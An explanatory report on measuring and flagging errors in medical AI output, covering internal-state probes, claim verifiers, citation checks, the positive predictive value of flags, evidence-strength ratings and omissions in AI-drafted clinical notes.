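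*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples from errors that varied. It tested several ways of detecting each kind, using four models on science and trivia questions.

| Signal | AUROC, errors that varied | AUROC, errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
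| Probe on internal states, tested on familiar material | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe on internal states, tested on new material | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy collapsed partly by definition, because the researchers chose the repeated errors for their lack of variation. The decline in the other signals is more informative. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As a product improves, a growing share of its remaining errors may therefore be undetectable by checking whether its answers agree.

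A second model can help detect errors that the first repeats every time. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong in the same way. Adding a probe on a second model's internal states raised the scores for detecting repeated errors to between 0.79 and 0.93. However, models trained on the same outdated guidelines could share more errors in medicine than these two did on general questions.

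### Probes on internal states

As an LLM processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict errors from these lists, the model's internal states. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of error. Training a probe requires many examples of text with the errors already marked.

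Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. They had models write long, detailed answers, then used another LLM to search the web and label each name, date or citation as supported or not. On Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 and a more elaborate one reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. The probe scores each token as the model writes it, with almost no extra computation.

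Errors in a probe's labels limit how accurate it can be. In a test with 904 errors planted in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labeling procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unaltered items as errors. A probe for invented items may also miss the levofloxacin error, because the drug, the drug label and the number all exist and only the combination is wrong.

Companies that sell access to closed models seldom expose their models' internal states. A team can instead run the finished text through an open model and probe that model. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.859 across tasks for this approach on RAGTruth, a collection of source-based LLM answers in which people have marked unsupported passages.

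That result appears to conflict with *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), which tested 22 detection methods on the same collection and found none clearly better than chance, with scores between 0.43 and 0.57. *PARALLAX* also found that four of six popular test sets, including the medical set MedHallu, place the correct and false answers together in the prompt. On one of these sets, comparing the wording of the two answers scored 0.98 without using a model's internal states. Probes trained on labeled errors still scored about 0.91 on one cleaner test set. *Grounding Probes* cautions that the same annotation rules produced its training and test labels, so its probes may have learned the rules as well as the errors. Because published results differ so much, a team has to test a probe on its own product's outputs, marked by clinicians.

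### Scoring individual claims

If a four-paragraph answer has only one score, the reader has to work out which sentence is likely to be wrong. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that marks out each span (a stretch of text making one claim) and scores it separately. To create the training labels, they sampled 20 further answers to each question and had an LLM judge whether each one supported, contradicted or did not mention the claim. The label is the share of answers that contradicted the claim, excluding those that did not mention it. The trained probe estimates that share from the original answer alone.

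On general questions, SpanUQ reached an AUROC of 0.908 to 0.944 across five models, while the models' stated confidence scored between 0.50 and 0.60. The comparison is a little unfair, because each model stated one confidence for the whole answer and the researchers applied it to every claim. The scores also measure how well the probe predicts disagreement between samples, not how well it predicts error. If a model repeats the same false claim in every sample, the claim is labeled as having low uncertainty, and the probe learns to reproduce that label. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

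People also judged 2,000 spans as correct or incorrect, which gives a better idea of what flags would achieve. They judged 18.6% to be wrong. Removing the fifth of spans with the highest scores lowered the error rate to 10.5%. Per 1,000 spans, that means 186 errors at the start and 84 among the 800 that remained, so the 200 removed spans contained about 102 errors. If the product had flagged those 200 spans instead of removing them, about half of the flags would have been right, and they would have covered 55% of the errors.

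Clinical summaries are a harder test because errors are rarer. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) used 100 discharge summaries written by doctors and 100 written by an LLM. Two medical experts had marked every passage that the account of the patient's hospital stay did not support. These passages made up 7.33% of the tokens in the doctors' summaries and 2.05% in the LLM's. The doctors may have known things that the account left out, so an unsupported passage is not necessarily false.

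Reverse Probing feeds an existing summary through an LLM twice, once with the hospital record and once without it. At each token, it compares the two probabilities:

difference = log p(with record) − log p(without record)

Suppose a model gives a drug name a probability of 2% without the patient's record and 60% with it. The difference in log probability is log 30, or about 3.4, and the record probably mentions the drug. If the probability hardly changes, the word may fit the sentence but have no basis in the record. A classifier trained on the experts' markings combines this difference with hundreds of other measurements, including the model's attention weights and its uncertainty about neighboring words.

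The classifier's AUROC on the LLM-written summaries was as high as 0.94. When errors are this rare, AUROC makes the classifier look better than it is, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, while PPV falls as they become rarer.

Xiao and colleagues therefore prefer the AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve), which is roughly the average PPV as the detector moves from flagging very little to catching every error. Flagging at random would score about 0.07 on the doctors' summaries and 0.02 on the LLM's, the same as the error prevalence in each. The best versions of Reverse Probing scored 0.60 and 0.31, while the best of eight older methods, adapted to the task, scored 0.13 and 0.21.

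This is a real improvement, but it is based on few errors, since the LLM-written summaries averaged only 1.14 unsupported passages each. The method also worked less well when a larger model read the text. On the doctors' summaries, 70-billion-parameter models scored no more than 0.39, while models about a tenth of the size scored at least 0.50.

### Comparing each claim with a source

A verifier compares the model's claims with a source instead of relying on the model's confidence, so in principle it can catch an error that the model repeats every time. Some verifiers use fixed rules. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun et al., 2025) describes one that breaks a summary and the patient's record into individual facts and compares their numbers, dates and negations. More often the verifier is another LLM, as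 in the products that check citations.

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, published in November, measured how such a verifier fails. They wrote 160 questions about four European cardiology guidelines, most of them built around real published cases. The system then worked through five steps:

1. GPT-5.4 answered the question in six or seven sentences, without seeing the guidelines.
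2. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answer into single claims.
3. A search retrieved the five guideline passages closest to each claim.
4. GPT-4.1-mini judged each claim supported, refuted or impossible to verify from those passages.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims, and the system checked the answer again, up to three times.

The researchers tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times, for a total of 1,920 checked answers. The verifier rejected 606 claims on the first pass, and the researchers checked each one by hand. Only 284 were hallucinations, many of them the same error in different runs. The verifier was wrong about 235. Another 50 claims agreed with a different source, and 37 followed another version of the guideline. Depending on the search method, 44.7% to 50.6% of the verifier's rejections were correct.

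After automatic correction, 32 of the 1,920 answers (1.7%) still contained an error that the verifier had refuted. Counted as claims, these errors fell from 284 to 49, or about sixfold. Masimov and colleagues report a roughly tenfold reduction, from 284 to 32, but this compares claims with answers. Correction itself introduced 17 of the 49 remaining errors, often because the verifier had refuted a correct claim and the rewriting model had then changed it.

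The 1.7% also leaves out errors that the verifier never noticed. To estimate these, a physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verifier's judgments and found five wrong. After weighting for how the sample was chosen, the estimated error rate among accepted claims is 3.2% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). That implies about 452 missed errors among all 14,274 accepted claims, so the verifier probably caught around 39% of the errors on the first pass (284 of 736), though the true figure could be anywhere from 23% to 75%.

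The errors the verifier missed were small and specific. For example, one answer gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Two thirds of the distinct hallucinations the verifier caught were also wrong numbers or recommendations stated too strongly or too weakly. Masimov and colleagues suggest adding a program that only compares numbers and the strength of recommendations, which would have caught four of the five missed errors.

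### Agreement between two verifiers

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 act as a second verifier on 906 of the claims: all 606 that the first had refuted and 300 that it had accepted. The two gave the same verdict 74.2% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The first verifier refuted 67% of these claims and the second refuted 43%. Two verifiers refuting claims at random at those rates would agree about 48% of the time, so κ = (0.742 − 0.478) / (1 − 0.478) ≈ 0.505. The verifiers' agreement was therefore about halfway between chance and perfect, which researchers conventionally call "moderate".

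The first verifier had refuted two thirds of the claims in this sample, a far larger share than in ordinary use. Reweighting to the real mix of claims would raise raw agreement to about 95%, because both verifiers accept nearly every claim in that mix, but κ would stay at about 0.48. A team that reported only the 95% would greatly overstate how much the two verifiers agree about errors.

Moderate agreement between verifiers can still be useful. The second verifier confirmed 234 of the first verifier's 284 objections to true hallucinations, but only 149 of its other 322 objections. Flagging only the claims that both refuted would raise the PPV from 47% to 61%, but would miss about a sixth of the errors the first verifier caught. Disagreement about claims the first verifier accepted was also informative. Three of the 11 that the second verifier disputed were wrong, compared with two of 89 others.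 Those error counts are tiny, and the second verifier was the same model that had written the answers, so it may repeat mistakes it made when writing them.

### If every objection became a flag

The verifier raised 606 flags in 1,920 short answers, about one for every three. A clinician who asks 39.5 questions a month, the OpenEvidence average, would see about 12 flags. At two minutes each, checking them would take 25 minutes, a quarter of the 100-minute monthly budget assumed earlier. She would find about six real errors and spend 13 of those minutes checking claims that were not hallucinations. The verifier would miss about nine more errors, which she might trust more because they weren't flagged.

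A product that gave longer answers might make 1,310 cited claims a month. If the verifier objected to the same share of them (about 4%), she would see 53 flags. Checking those would take an hour and three quarters, which is more than her whole time budget, and over half of that time would go to claims without a hallucination. If she were in a hurry, she might also believe a false objection and "correct" a sound claim, as the rewriting model did.

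### Judging a signal

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so about 90% of answers scored at 90% should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy across the groups. Calibration matters if the product shows the score to readers or uses it to estimate how many errors remain.

Good calibration does not show that a confidence signal can pick out the errors. A product that is right 83% of the time and labels every answer "83% likely" is perfectly calibrated but does not help clinicians decide which answers to check. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho found a less extreme case when they compared GPT-6 Sol with Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to fixed options and writes no text. Jev's calibration error on the exam questions was less than half as large (0.063 against 0.146),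 but both models were about 94% accurate on the half of their answers with the highest confidence. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that adjusting one parameter removed most of the calibration error in two overconfident models, but setting aside doubtful answers helped substantially only for the most accurate model.

A more practical test is to flag only as many outputs as readers can handle, starting with those scored most likely to be wrong, and count how many of the flagged outputs are wrong. Two studies, SpanUQ and *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), allow a rough version of this test. The second scored each sentence of a clinical summary by how strongly the model's attention had focused on a particular part of the source. The table shows the results implied by flagging the most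 doubtful fifth of each text.

| Signal | Text | Error prevalence | Flags that are right (PPV) | Errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | General answers | 18.6% | 27% | 29% |
| SpanUQ | General answers | 18.6% | 51% | 55% |
| Attention to the source | Clinical summaries | 38.3% | 82% | 43% |

The attention signal had an AUROC of only 0.77. Its PPV is still the highest, mainly because more than a third of all the sentences it was tested on were unfaithful to the source. PPVs from texts with such different error rates do not show which signal is better. To choose between signals, a team should test them all on the same sample of its own outputs, with the same number of flags for each. The attention signal's AUROC also fell to 0.59 when a general-purpose model was used instead of one trained on medical data.

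All of these measures count a wrong publication year and a wrong dose as one error each. A team can correct for that by having clinicians grade the errors in its test sample for potential harm before they see any scores. Suppose two signals each raise 50 flags, and the first finds 20 errors, two of them dangerous, while the second finds 12 errors, eight of them dangerous. The second has a lower PPV but makes better use of a physician's time.

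## Checking citations and flagging the doubtful ones

A cited claim is easier to check than an uncited one because the citation identifies the document that should contain the evidence. Part of the verifier's work is then a simple lookup, but the rest takes judgment, and the last step requires knowing the patient.

### Five questions about a citation

| Question | What a program can do | What is left for a person |
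|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look it up in a database | Sources that no database lists |
| Does the link or identifier lead to that source? | Open it and compare the title, authors and year | Very little |
| Is the quoted passage in the source? | Search the text for the passage | Documents the program cannot open |
| Does the passage support the whole claim? | Have an LLM compare the two | Confirming or rejecting the LLM's objections |
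| Does the claim fit this patient? | Point out obvious mismatches with the record | The decision itself |

The checks take more work from top to bottom. Searching a document for a quote takes a computer a fraction of a second. Judging whether a passage supports a claim means comparing every detail of the claim with the passage, which an LLM can do, though it makes some mistakes. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, groups the questions into whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. It warns that the usual way of displaying citations often shows only that a source exists.

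The levofloxacin citation passes the first three checks. The drug label exists, the link opens it, and it contains the passage about kidney function. The citation fails on support, because the label gives a threshold of 50 and the answer gives 30. This patient's creatinine clearance is 38, so the error would lead to a full dose when she needs a reduced one. The same error wouldn't change the dose for a patient with a clearance of 80. A program connected to the patient's record could check whether the error affects the dose, but if her kidney function is changing daily, the physician still has to judge whether the reading of 38 is current.

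Checks that a cited paper exists work on a very large scale. HealthDay (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University built an automated system to look for fabricated references in medical papers. They ran it on 97.1 million references that had a PMID (the number that identifies a paper in PubMed, the main index of medical research) and excluded the other 23%, which had none. A product team will have the same problem with drug labels and many guidelines, which also lack PMIDs.

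The program has to consult a database. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, found that LLM judges rated fabricated citations as valid when they had no outside data to check them against. *CITECHECK* (2026) describes a program that retrieves candidate records and has an LLM compare them with the reference. The program judged 88.9% of its test references correctly, 5.7 percentage points more than the best LLM prompted with instructions and examples.

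Teams also have to decide which reference errors to flag. Systematic reviews have found that human authors make errors in about one in four references in medical journal articles, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. A wrong page number rarely affects a patient, so it seldom needs a flag.

### Working links and unsupported statements

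SourceCheckup, an early large test of whether medical citations support their claims, dates from the period when many chatbots still invented web addresses. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, describe how it works:

1. GPT-4 writes a question based on a medical web page. The researchers used 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic, the physicians' reference UpToDate and the Reddit forum r/AskDocs.
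2. The model being tested answers the question and lists its sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into single statements. For example, a sentence giving one disease rate for men and another for women becomes two statements.
4. The program downloads the sources, and GPT-4 judges whether each source supports each statement.

GPT-4 with web search did best of the five models. Its links worked 99.2% of the time, but its sources supported only 69.4% of its statements and fully supported 54.3% of its answers. For Gemini Pro, without web search, the figures were 41.3%, 14.3% and 7.6%. The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025), covers seven models and 800 questions. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search were still unsupported.

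These models are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. SourceCheckup also counted a statement as supported if any source in the answer supported it, even if the statement cited a different one. A clinician who clicks the link beside a sentence may therefore find support less often than these figures suggest. A product's own verifier should check each claim against the source attached to it.

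The unsupported statements were also concentrated in certain answers. GPT-4 with web search made about six statements per answer. If each statement had an independent 69.4% chance of being supported, about 10% of answers would have been fully supported, but 54.3% were. One reason is that more than 20% of the answers had no sources. Readers would learn as much from a single notice at the top of such an answer as from six flags.

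Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of three physicians on 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' majority view on 88% of the pairs, while the physicians agreed with one another on an average of 85.2%. This comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because a majority view varies less than one physician's opinion. GPT-4 agreed with the individual physicians on 81%, 85% and 88% of pairs, about as often as they agreed with one another.

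That is a good result for GPT-4, but the question is hard even for physicians. Any two of them disagreed about support on roughly one pair in seven. However good the verifier is, it will therefore flag some claims on which careful readers would disagree.

Physicians reviewed 110 statements by GPT-4 with web search that the verifier had called unsupported, and agreed that 105 were unsupported. Used as flags, the verifier's objections would have had a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 95%. This is high partly because three in ten statements overall were unsupported.

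Citation quality also depended on the test questions. The sources cited by GPT-4 with web search fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, but only around 30% of its answers to questions from Reddit. Patients and doctors ask messier questions than those based on a fact page, so a team should test its citations on questions from its own users.

### What the OpenEvidence audit checked

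Some products now search the literature before they write an answer, which makes invented references much less likely. In the audit of 4,979 OpenEvidence citations, Lotan and colleagues confirmed no fabricated references and found attribution errors in three abstracts. In a much smaller comparison, *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations but only 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33. Of the rest, 5 were fabricated and 21 mentioned guidelines too vaguely to look up.

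The audit checked whether the references existed and described characteristics such as how recent they were. Lotan and colleagues state that they did not assess whether the references support OpenEvidence's claims. Their result is encouraging on the first question in the table, but it does not show how often a clinician who opened one of the cited papers would find the claim in it.

Another system cited relevant papers whose abstracts often did not state its claims. Ahmed and colleagues built a database of facts about six rare nerve and muscle diseases, each linked to a source, and had GPT-4.1 write answers from it. All 203 PMIDs in the answers led to papers in the right field. GPT-4.1 then compared 200 claims with the abstracts they cited. It judged that the abstracts directly supported 53% of the claims and contradicted 1%. For the other 46%, it judged that the abstract was on the right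 topic but did not state the claim.

Ahmed and colleagues report this as 99% agreement because they count every claim that the abstract did not contradict. For a clinician verifying a dose, 53% is more relevant. That figure may be too low, since the full papers could contain details that the abstracts omit. A verifier that reads only abstracts will raise false flags for the same reason.

### From a claim to a quote that supports it

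If a product shows the supporting words next to each claim, the clinician may not have to open the source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University tested how well 14 LLMs can supply these quotes. Their program gave each model relevant sections from four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model answered each of 222 invented clinical questions in two or three sentences, attaching a short word-for-word quote to every claim.

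The program then found the sentences that made a clinical claim and checked whether each had a citation. It searched the cited section for the quote, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation, and allowing an ellipsis in the middle. Finally, an LLM judge, shown only the question, the claim and the quotes, decided whether the quotes supported every point. The table gives the share of all claims that passed, for six of the models.

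| Model | Has a word-for-word quote | Quotes fully support the claim | After a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the models could copy text accurately, so the third question in the list of five is close to solved for them. They differed much more in whether they copied enough of it. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims, but those quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to prevent preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The quote covered the drug, dose and purpose, but not the starting time.

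Across all 14 models, the judge classified about 87% of these shortfalls as additions like the starting time, where the claim contained a detail missing from the quote. Another 9% overstated the strength of a recommendation, for example by turning "should" into "must", and 4% extended a recommendation to a wider group of patients. These last two types are less common, but they could lead a clinician to treat someone the guideline does not cover.

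Claim length explains only part of the difference between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 5 wrote longer claims, which contain more details to support. But even for claims of fewer than 25 words, its quotes fully supported the claim 59.3% of the time, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.4's.

Much of the missing evidence was in guideline sections the models had already read. Zhang and colleagues had an LLM search those sections for quotes to support the missing details, and a program confirmed that the quotes appeared there. This raised Claude Opus 5 from 37.1% to 85.1%. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the program checked only that the new quotes were genuine, and no second judge confirmed that they supplied the missing support.

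Scores also rose when the instruction was changed from requesting a "SHORT" passage to requesting one that supports "EVERY" point in the claim. Claude Opus 5 reached 54.0% and GPT-5.4 reached 88.2%. Claude Opus 5's score was 17 percentage points higher than in the run in the table, but two other runs with the original instruction scored about 43%, so the real gain is probably closer to 13 points.

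These repairs greatly reduce the number of flags a clinician would have to check. Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims in 222 answers, and its quotes didn't adequately support 414 of them, or about 1.9 per answer. At that rate, a clinician who asks 39.5 questions a month, the OpenEvidence average, would see about 74 flags. Checking them at two minutes each would take almost two and a half hours, well over the 100 minutes a month assumed earlier. After the search for better quotes, only 98 claims still lacked adequate support, which would mean about 17 flags a month and 35 minutes of checking.

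How many flags remain also depends on the judge. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with two human annotators, both co-authors, on 70 pairs and found high agreement (κ = 0.81 and 0.86). A different LLM, Grok 4.3, was stricter. It found full support for 64.1% of GPT-5.4's quoted claims, compared with 76.9% for the main judge. With Grok 4.3 as the verifier, the same answers would have produced about one and a half times as many flags.

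This was also a favorable test, as the researchers acknowledge, because they wrote every question from a guideline passage that answers it. In a clinic, the guidelines may not cover the question. A claim can also be wrong despite being supported, if the guideline is out of date, or right even though its quote is inadequate.

### Real identifiers attached to the wrong papers

General-purpose models still make citation errors that the easier checks would catch, even when the models can search the web. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarizes a preprint by Shin and colleagues, who had three models write 270 review articles on cardiology topics. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of those from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

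Pure fabrication accounted for only 0.6% of the errors. In 77% of them, the reference gave a genuine PMID that belonged to a different article. Because the link opens a real paper, a hurried reader may not notice that it is the wrong one.

Yesil Science also concludes that popular topics are as prone to errors as obscure ones, because the difference between topics was not statistically significant. The p-value was 0.052, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the result doesn't rule out a difference.

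Other tests have found the same pattern in models that cite from memory. Ahmed and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to give a PMID for every clinical claim about the rare diseases. Of the 577 PMIDs it produced, 34 did not exist, 455 belonged to papers in unrelated fields, and only 88 belonged to papers in the right field. Checking only whether each PMID exists would have caught 34 of the 489 bad ones, about 7%. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a test on orthopedic guidelines, found that 7% of 2,736 references were fabricated but 37% had a wrong PMID.

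Leaving out the identifier doesn't solve the problem. Without the instruction to cite PMIDs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave references such as "Wolfe et al., 2016", which matches more than 600 papers in PubMed. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that a reader would need two to five minutes to identify the paper from such a reference.

A program can catch a mismatched identifier by opening the record it points to and comparing the title with the one in the reference. It can often fix the error by searching for the title and inserting the right PMID, in which case the clinician doesn't need a flag. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* (Shi et al.) compared six AI systems that write medical research papers and tried adding a step that verifies and repairs citations. The rate of hallucinated references ranged from 2.9% to 36.8% across the systems.

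A reviewer of that paper objected that the repair step undermines the paper's use of clean citations as a sign of sound research. The same worry applies to clinical answers. A repaired link makes an answer look well sourced, but the right paper may support the claim no better than the wrong one did. The verifier should therefore rerun the support check on the new source after any repair.

### When most flags are right and when most are wrong

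Shin and colleagues also tested an automated checker on 270 references that experts had already classified. The checker is based on chain-of-verification, a method in which an LLM writes questions that would expose an error and answers them separately. According to Yesil Science, it caught 60 of the 62 bad references (96.8% sensitivity). It wrongly flagged about 3 of the 208 sound ones (98.6% specificity).

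Those figures are excellent, but the PPV also depends on the prevalence of errors. The table shows the checker applied to 10,000 citations at three prevalences. The first two are the rates for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and the third is an assumed rate for a much better product.

| Error prevalence | Wrong citations | Wrong and flagged | Correct but flagged | All flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
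| 29.2% | 2,920 | 2,827 | 99 | 2,926 | 97% |
| 11.5% | 1,150 | 1,113 | 124 | 1,237 | 90% |
| 1% | 100 | 97 | 139 | 236 | 41% |

At a prevalence of 29.2%, a clinician who opens a flag will almost always find a real problem. At 1%, about six flags in ten are false alarms. The formula behind the last column is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

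For the bottom row, that is (0.968 × 0.01) / (0.968 × 0.01 + 0.014 × 0.99) ≈ 0.41.

This kind of flag would be even less reliable if bad references are as rare as the OpenEvidence audit suggests. With three errors in 4,979 citations, the checker would be expected to catch all three and raise about 70 false alarms, so only about 4% of its flags would be right. A product with references that good should instead direct its readers' attention to whether the cited sources support its claims.

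The 41% is uncertain because the specificity was estimated from three false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate is roughly 0.3% to 4.2%. At 1% prevalence, the PPV could be from about 19% to 77%, while at 29.2% prevalence it would stay above 90%. A team whose product makes few errors needs to test its checker on several thousand sound citations, because a few hundred are too few to estimate its false alarm rate well.

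Flags can take too long to check even when their PPV is high. At 29.2% prevalence, a clinician whose answers contained 1,310 citations a month would see about 383 flags and need almost 13 hours to check them at two minutes each. At that rate, the team would do better to fix the product. At 1% prevalence, she would see about 31 flags, 13 of them correct, and need about an hour. Whether finding 13 bad citations is worth an hour of her time depends on how much harm they could do.

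The checker's figures also probably don't apply to whether a source supports the claim, which is harder to check. Most of the errors Shin and colleagues found were identifiers that led to another article, which a program can detect by comparing titles. The verifier tested by Masimov and colleagues caught only an estimated 39% of support errors. A team should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each check, because a combined figure would mostly reflect the easy ones.

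### A flag that shows the claim beside the passage

The grey mark in the levofloxacin answer leaves the physician to find the problem in the label herself. The verifier has already found it, and the flag can show her the result. When she opens it, she could see three lines:

- **Answer:** reduce the dose if creatinine clearance is below 30 ml per minute
- **Cited label:** reduce the dose if creatinine clearance is below 50 ml per minute
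- **Failed check:** the threshold in the answer differs from the one in the source

The clinician can compare two numbers in a few seconds and see that her patient's 38 falls between them. If she doubts the comparison, she can follow a link to the full passage and read the surrounding text.

Naming the failed check matters because different failures call for different responses. The product can also usually try to fix the problem before showing the reader anything.

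| Failed check | What the product can try first | What the reader sees if the problem remains |
|---|---|---|
| Source not found | Search by title and author | "No record of this paper found" |
| Link leads to another source | Find the right identifier | The cited title beside the title that opened |
| Quote not in the source | Look for the closest matching text | The quote beside that text |
| Passage supports only part of the claim | Search the source for the missing detail | The unsupported words, highlighted in the claim |
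| Passage contradicts the claim | Nothing automatic | The two conflicting statements, side by side |

A contradiction should not trigger an automatic correction, because the verifier may be wrong, as it often was in the cardiology experiment.

Contradictions also need their own flag because they are easily lost among lesser problems. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the models attached genuine quotes to 7,049 claims. The judge found that the quotes only partly supported 3,027 of these claims and contradicted just two. If every problem produced the same flag, only about one flag in 1,500 would mark a contradiction. These models were given the guideline text, so contradictions may be more common in products that write first and look for sources afterwards.

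The verifier may select the wrong passage for the side-by-side display. A long drug label can give one threshold for pneumonia and another for a urinary infection, and a flag that shows the wrong one makes a correct dose look like an error. Printing the passage's heading, with the condition and the group of patients it applies to, would help the physician notice the mismatch and answer the fifth question, whether the claim fits her patient.

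### Ratings of evidence strength

In July 2026, OpenEvidence (2026) announced EvidenceGrade, a feature that grades the quality of the published evidence cited in every answer. It adapts GRADE, a method that the World Health Organization and many guideline panels use to rate how certain a body of evidence is. A GRADE rating depends partly on the design of the studies, whether their results agree, and how directly they apply to the question. According to Pennic (2026), EvidenceGrade addresses AI models' tendency to give a small observational study the same weight as a randomized, placebo-controlled trial.

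A claim can match its source exactly and still rest on a study of 12 patients, which a citation flag wouldn't show. Formal evidence reviews cover only a small share of the questions clinicians ask, so an automated rating of evidence strength could help with the rest, provided it is accurate.

But EvidenceGrade does not show whether the evidence supports the sentence that cites it. If an answer misquotes a dose from a large, well-run trial, the trial still deserves a high grade. OpenEvidence makes this distinction in a heading in a later press release, "Grading the Evidence, Not the Answers". A busy reader may still take a high grade as a sign that someone has checked the claim, and so be less likely to open the source.

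A team that checks both whether a source supports the claim and how strong the source is should show the two results separately. A single "citation quality" score could give the same middling rating to a strong trial that contradicts the claim and a weak study that fully supports it. The clinician needs to correct the claim in the first case, but only needs to be cautious about relying on it in the second, where the claim reports its source accurately.

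Strength ratings can also turn into general warnings. Ahmed and colleagues' system rates each fact gold, silver or bronze. A bronze fact comes from a single source and deserves extra scrutiny before anyone acts on it. In their tests, 89% of the 26,139 facts the system retrieved were bronze. A clinician who saw that label on nine facts in ten would have little reason to check one of them rather than another.

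## Finding what the AI left out

A 74-year-old man spends six days in hospital with pneumonia. On the third day he develops atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke, and his doctors start him on apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. An LLM drafts the discharge summary for his family doctor. It covers the pneumonia, the antibiotics and the follow-up X-ray, and every line is correct, but it leaves out the atrial fibrillation and the apixaban. The family doctor has only the summary and doesn't renew the prescription when it runs out.

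This error is an omission, which means the output leaves out something important. A verifier that checks each claim in the summary against the record would miss it, because the record supports every claim. To find the omission, a program has to start from the record, work out what belongs in the summary and check whether it is there.

### How common omissions are

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ten physicians' comments on 147 AI chart summaries. The comments mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations five times. One summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of its source notes mentioned the assessment.

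The physicians recorded only what they happened to notice, so those counts are not error rates. The product ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could process only 8,192 tokens at a time, so some notes didn't fit. Newer models can process far more.

An AI scribe drafts the visit note from the recorded conversation. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month pilot of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Physicians checked 356 drafts of their own visit notes for four types of error. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

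| Type of error | Drafts with the error | Drafts where it rated 4 or 5 | Share rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 | 11% |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 | 22% |
| Accidental inclusion (real content from the visit, misattributed or wrongly included) | 33 (9.3%) | 5 | 15% |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 | 50% |

Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were twice as likely to be dangerous. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), cites a similar pattern, in which 44% of hallucinated sentences could cause major harm, compared with 16.7% of omissions. Still, the serious omissions in the Davis pilot included a CT scan that the physician had discussed and a patient's report of weight loss and fatigue.

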